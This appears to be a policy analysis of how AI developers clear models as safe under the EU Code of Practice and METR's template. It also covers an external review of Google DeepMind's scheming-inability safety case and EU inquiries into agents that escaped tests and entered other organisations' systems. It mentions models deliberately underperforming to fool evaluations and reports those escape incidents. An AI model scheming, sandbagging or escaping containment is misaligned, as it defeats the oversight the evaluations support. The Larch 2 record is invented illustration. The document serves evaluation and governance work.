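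P(B has it) ≤ P(A has it) + P(B has it and A lacks it)

Suppose there is a 1% chance at each comparison that the newer model has the ability while the older one lacks it. The table adds this chance to the probabilities from the earlier example.

| Clearance | Good test and nesting holds | Weak elicitation or broken nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, by inference | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Model B, compared with A | At most 1.15% | At most 2.4% |
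| Model E, after four comparisons in a row | At most 4.15% | At most 5.4% |

The last figure is slightly above the 5% that the developer assumed before testing the first model, so by then the original pass gives little reason for confidence.

The 1% is likely to be too low if nesting fails. A developer that compares models on lower-tier tests will not notice when a new model gains a specialised ability that those tests do not measure. The same gap in the tests affects both the inference from lower to higher tiers and the comparison between models. A mistake about model A also affects every later model cleared by comparison with A, so a developer needs to know which clearances depend on which.

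The Code doesn't make clear whether a similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, five successive "minor" gains of 3% compound to 16%, which no single comparison would show.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Some developers are so far behind the leading companies that full testing may seem wasteful. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers them a draft policy with a much cheaper clearance. A developer can treat a model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risks are concerned, if three things are true:

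- It scores below the best models of early 2024 on general benchmarks, such as questions, mathematics and programming.
- It scores substantially below both those models and human experts on inexpensive benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The model must score below the threshold on every benchmark. METR leaves the thresholds blank but lists reference scores. On ProtocolQA, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%.

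The general benchmarks support a kind of inherited clearance, because they place the model below systems that people were already using. The hazard benchmarks support an inference from how the model answers questions to whether it could contribute to real attacks, at every tier of danger at once. The condition about training data excludes specialised biology models, which are the most likely exception to the assumption that a model with higher-level dangerous abilities also has the lower-level ones.

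METR's conditions are easier to check and less prone to drift than the Code's rules for similarly safe models, because a developer compares each model with fixed scores. But the developer does not have to look for new risk scenarios or differences in design, and could overlook a model that is dangerous because of unusual tools. The early-2024 threshold also falls further behind the frontier each year, so fewer developers can use it.

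Once a model breaks any of the conditions, the developer has to begin full testing and repeat it for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. At this stage METR sets a much stricter standard for a rule-out evaluation. The task must seem necessary for the dangerous ability, and the model must remain unable to do it even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with the weights might make. METR also allows a developer to argue by comparing the model's general abilities with those of a model that has already had these tests.

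### Reopening a clearance

Under the Code, developers must review their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also update the Model Report for each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is similarly safe for every risk. Leading developers now release models so often that many will be superseded before their first scheduled update, so reviews prompted by events are more important.

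A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Code's examples include:

- a condition that the developer had listed in advance as one that would defeat its reasoning;
- a material change in the model's abilities through further training, new tools or more computing per task;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
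- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the tests were a poor guide to real behaviour, or much better ways of testing.

New evidence can undermine an inferred clearance even if the model has not changed. If researchers found an exception to nesting, developers would have to review every clearance that relied on nesting.

The developer must finish the new assessment before it releases a change to a model already on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The Code is more precise about reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

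A developer that reopens a clearance may reach the same decision with better evidence. If it finds that the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

A safety case can also include limits on its own use. Under METR's template, a developer writes one before scaling up a leading model, stating how much further training would be safe. A third party has to approve it, and the developer has to stop training at the approved limit. While training continues, such a limit is more useful than a calendar date because the model's ability depends on the training. After release, the developer has to watch for better tools and new uses, and revise the safety case as the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues sets out.

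### What reviewers found missing from Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and an understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

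The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise looks easy to defend, because only one of the abilities has to be missing. If Google DeepMind were 90% sure that each was missing, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. But the judgements may not be independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed could make both wrong by appearing to lack both abilities.

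*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months on the safety case. They praised it as unusually explicit, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsher than Google DeepMind intended.

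They found other gaps in its scope. The table sets these beside what the Code now requires in a Model Report.

| Missing from the safety case | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| The decision it was meant to support | How the developer decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision |
| A definition of "severe harm" | An estimate of the probability and severity of each risk |
| Whether "the model" included tools, memory and safeguards | The versions in use, and assumptions about how people will build them into products |
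| Whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | How the model has been used and is expected to be used |
| Whether it covered honest mistakes, or human misuse combined with a model's own aims | The risks identified and the scenarios considered |
| How long it remained valid, and what would show that it no longer did | The foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would fail, but no expiry date |

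The gap about validity is particularly serious because the safety case relies on models lacking some abilities that developers want to improve. A model that understands its situation and can plan is more useful to customers. Google DeepMind expected its argument to hold in the near future, but it was presumably also working to improve these abilities, which would make one of the argument's premises false.

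The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaved in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. A Model Report could have this weakness even if every row of the table were filled in.

Outside checking may also take longer than the interval between models. Their review took about three months, roughly the time between full assessments of recent Gemini models. By the time they published it in April 2026, Google had released both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reviewers who started during development and had better access to the company might have influenced a release.

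### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments for testing models itself. These powers come from the AI Act, so they also apply to developers that have not signed the Code, and signing does not prove compliance.

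The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that by November all the companies had answered the safety questions and officials were analysing the replies. On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said officials had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

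As of October, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction over the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Lawyers may also dispute its authority, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, though a Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, under which a serious incident with one model can be a reason to update the reports on similar models already on sale.

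The published accounts of these requests do not mention the AI Office checking whether a developer was right to clear a particular model at a particular tier. The questions about outside evaluators could lead to such a check, since a developer that used none has to show that the model was similarly safe or that it searched for evaluators and found none. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about evaluation results.

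Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true for signatories of the Code, because the AI Office can ask for their key decisions and their reasons for choosing their methods. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and if a developer treated the higher tier as ruled out without recording a decision, there may be nothing to request.

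### A record for a tier cleared by inference

The record below is for an invented model and uses the probabilities from the earlier worked example. Its expiry date and list of the models that depend on the clearance go beyond the Code.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and use | Larch 2, available only through the developer's own servers |
| Claim | Larch 2 cannot find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The developer has not tested this directly. |
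| Evidence | Larch 2 failed all 100 attempts to break into a moderately defended test network, so its success rate per attempt is probably below 3%. Testers used a version that does not refuse, the best available tools and 48 hours per attempt. |
| Safety margin | Larch 2 also failed when testers gave it half of the solution. |
| Assumption: nesting | Any model with the higher ability could break into the test network. Two outside experts looked for exceptions and found none among general-purpose models. |
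| Assumption: miss rate | The test would wrongly pass a model with the higher ability at most 2% of the time. This is a guess, because the developer had no such model to try. |
| Assumption: honest effort | Larch 2 did not deliberately underperform. Testers read its reasoning and found no sign of this. |
| Probability that the claim is false | 0.15% if the assumptions hold; 1.4% if elicitation was weak or nesting fails for one model in five |
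| Related clearances | Inherited from no other model. Larch 2 Mini relies on this record. |
| Decision | Approved by the head of safety on December 1, 2026. One reviewer disagreed and wanted a direct test; her reasons are attached. |
| Expiry date | March 1, 2027, half the Code's six-month interval, because there was no direct test |
| Review before release | Further training, new tools, or a larger computing budget than in the test |
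| Immediate review | Anyone gets Larch 2 to break into a comparable network; a serious incident or near miss involves it or a similar model; researchers find an exception to nesting or signs of deliberate underperformance |
| Action during an immediate review | Apply the higher tier's safeguards to Larch 2 and Larch 2 Mini, restrict access to both if those safeguards are not ready, and test the higher ability directly |
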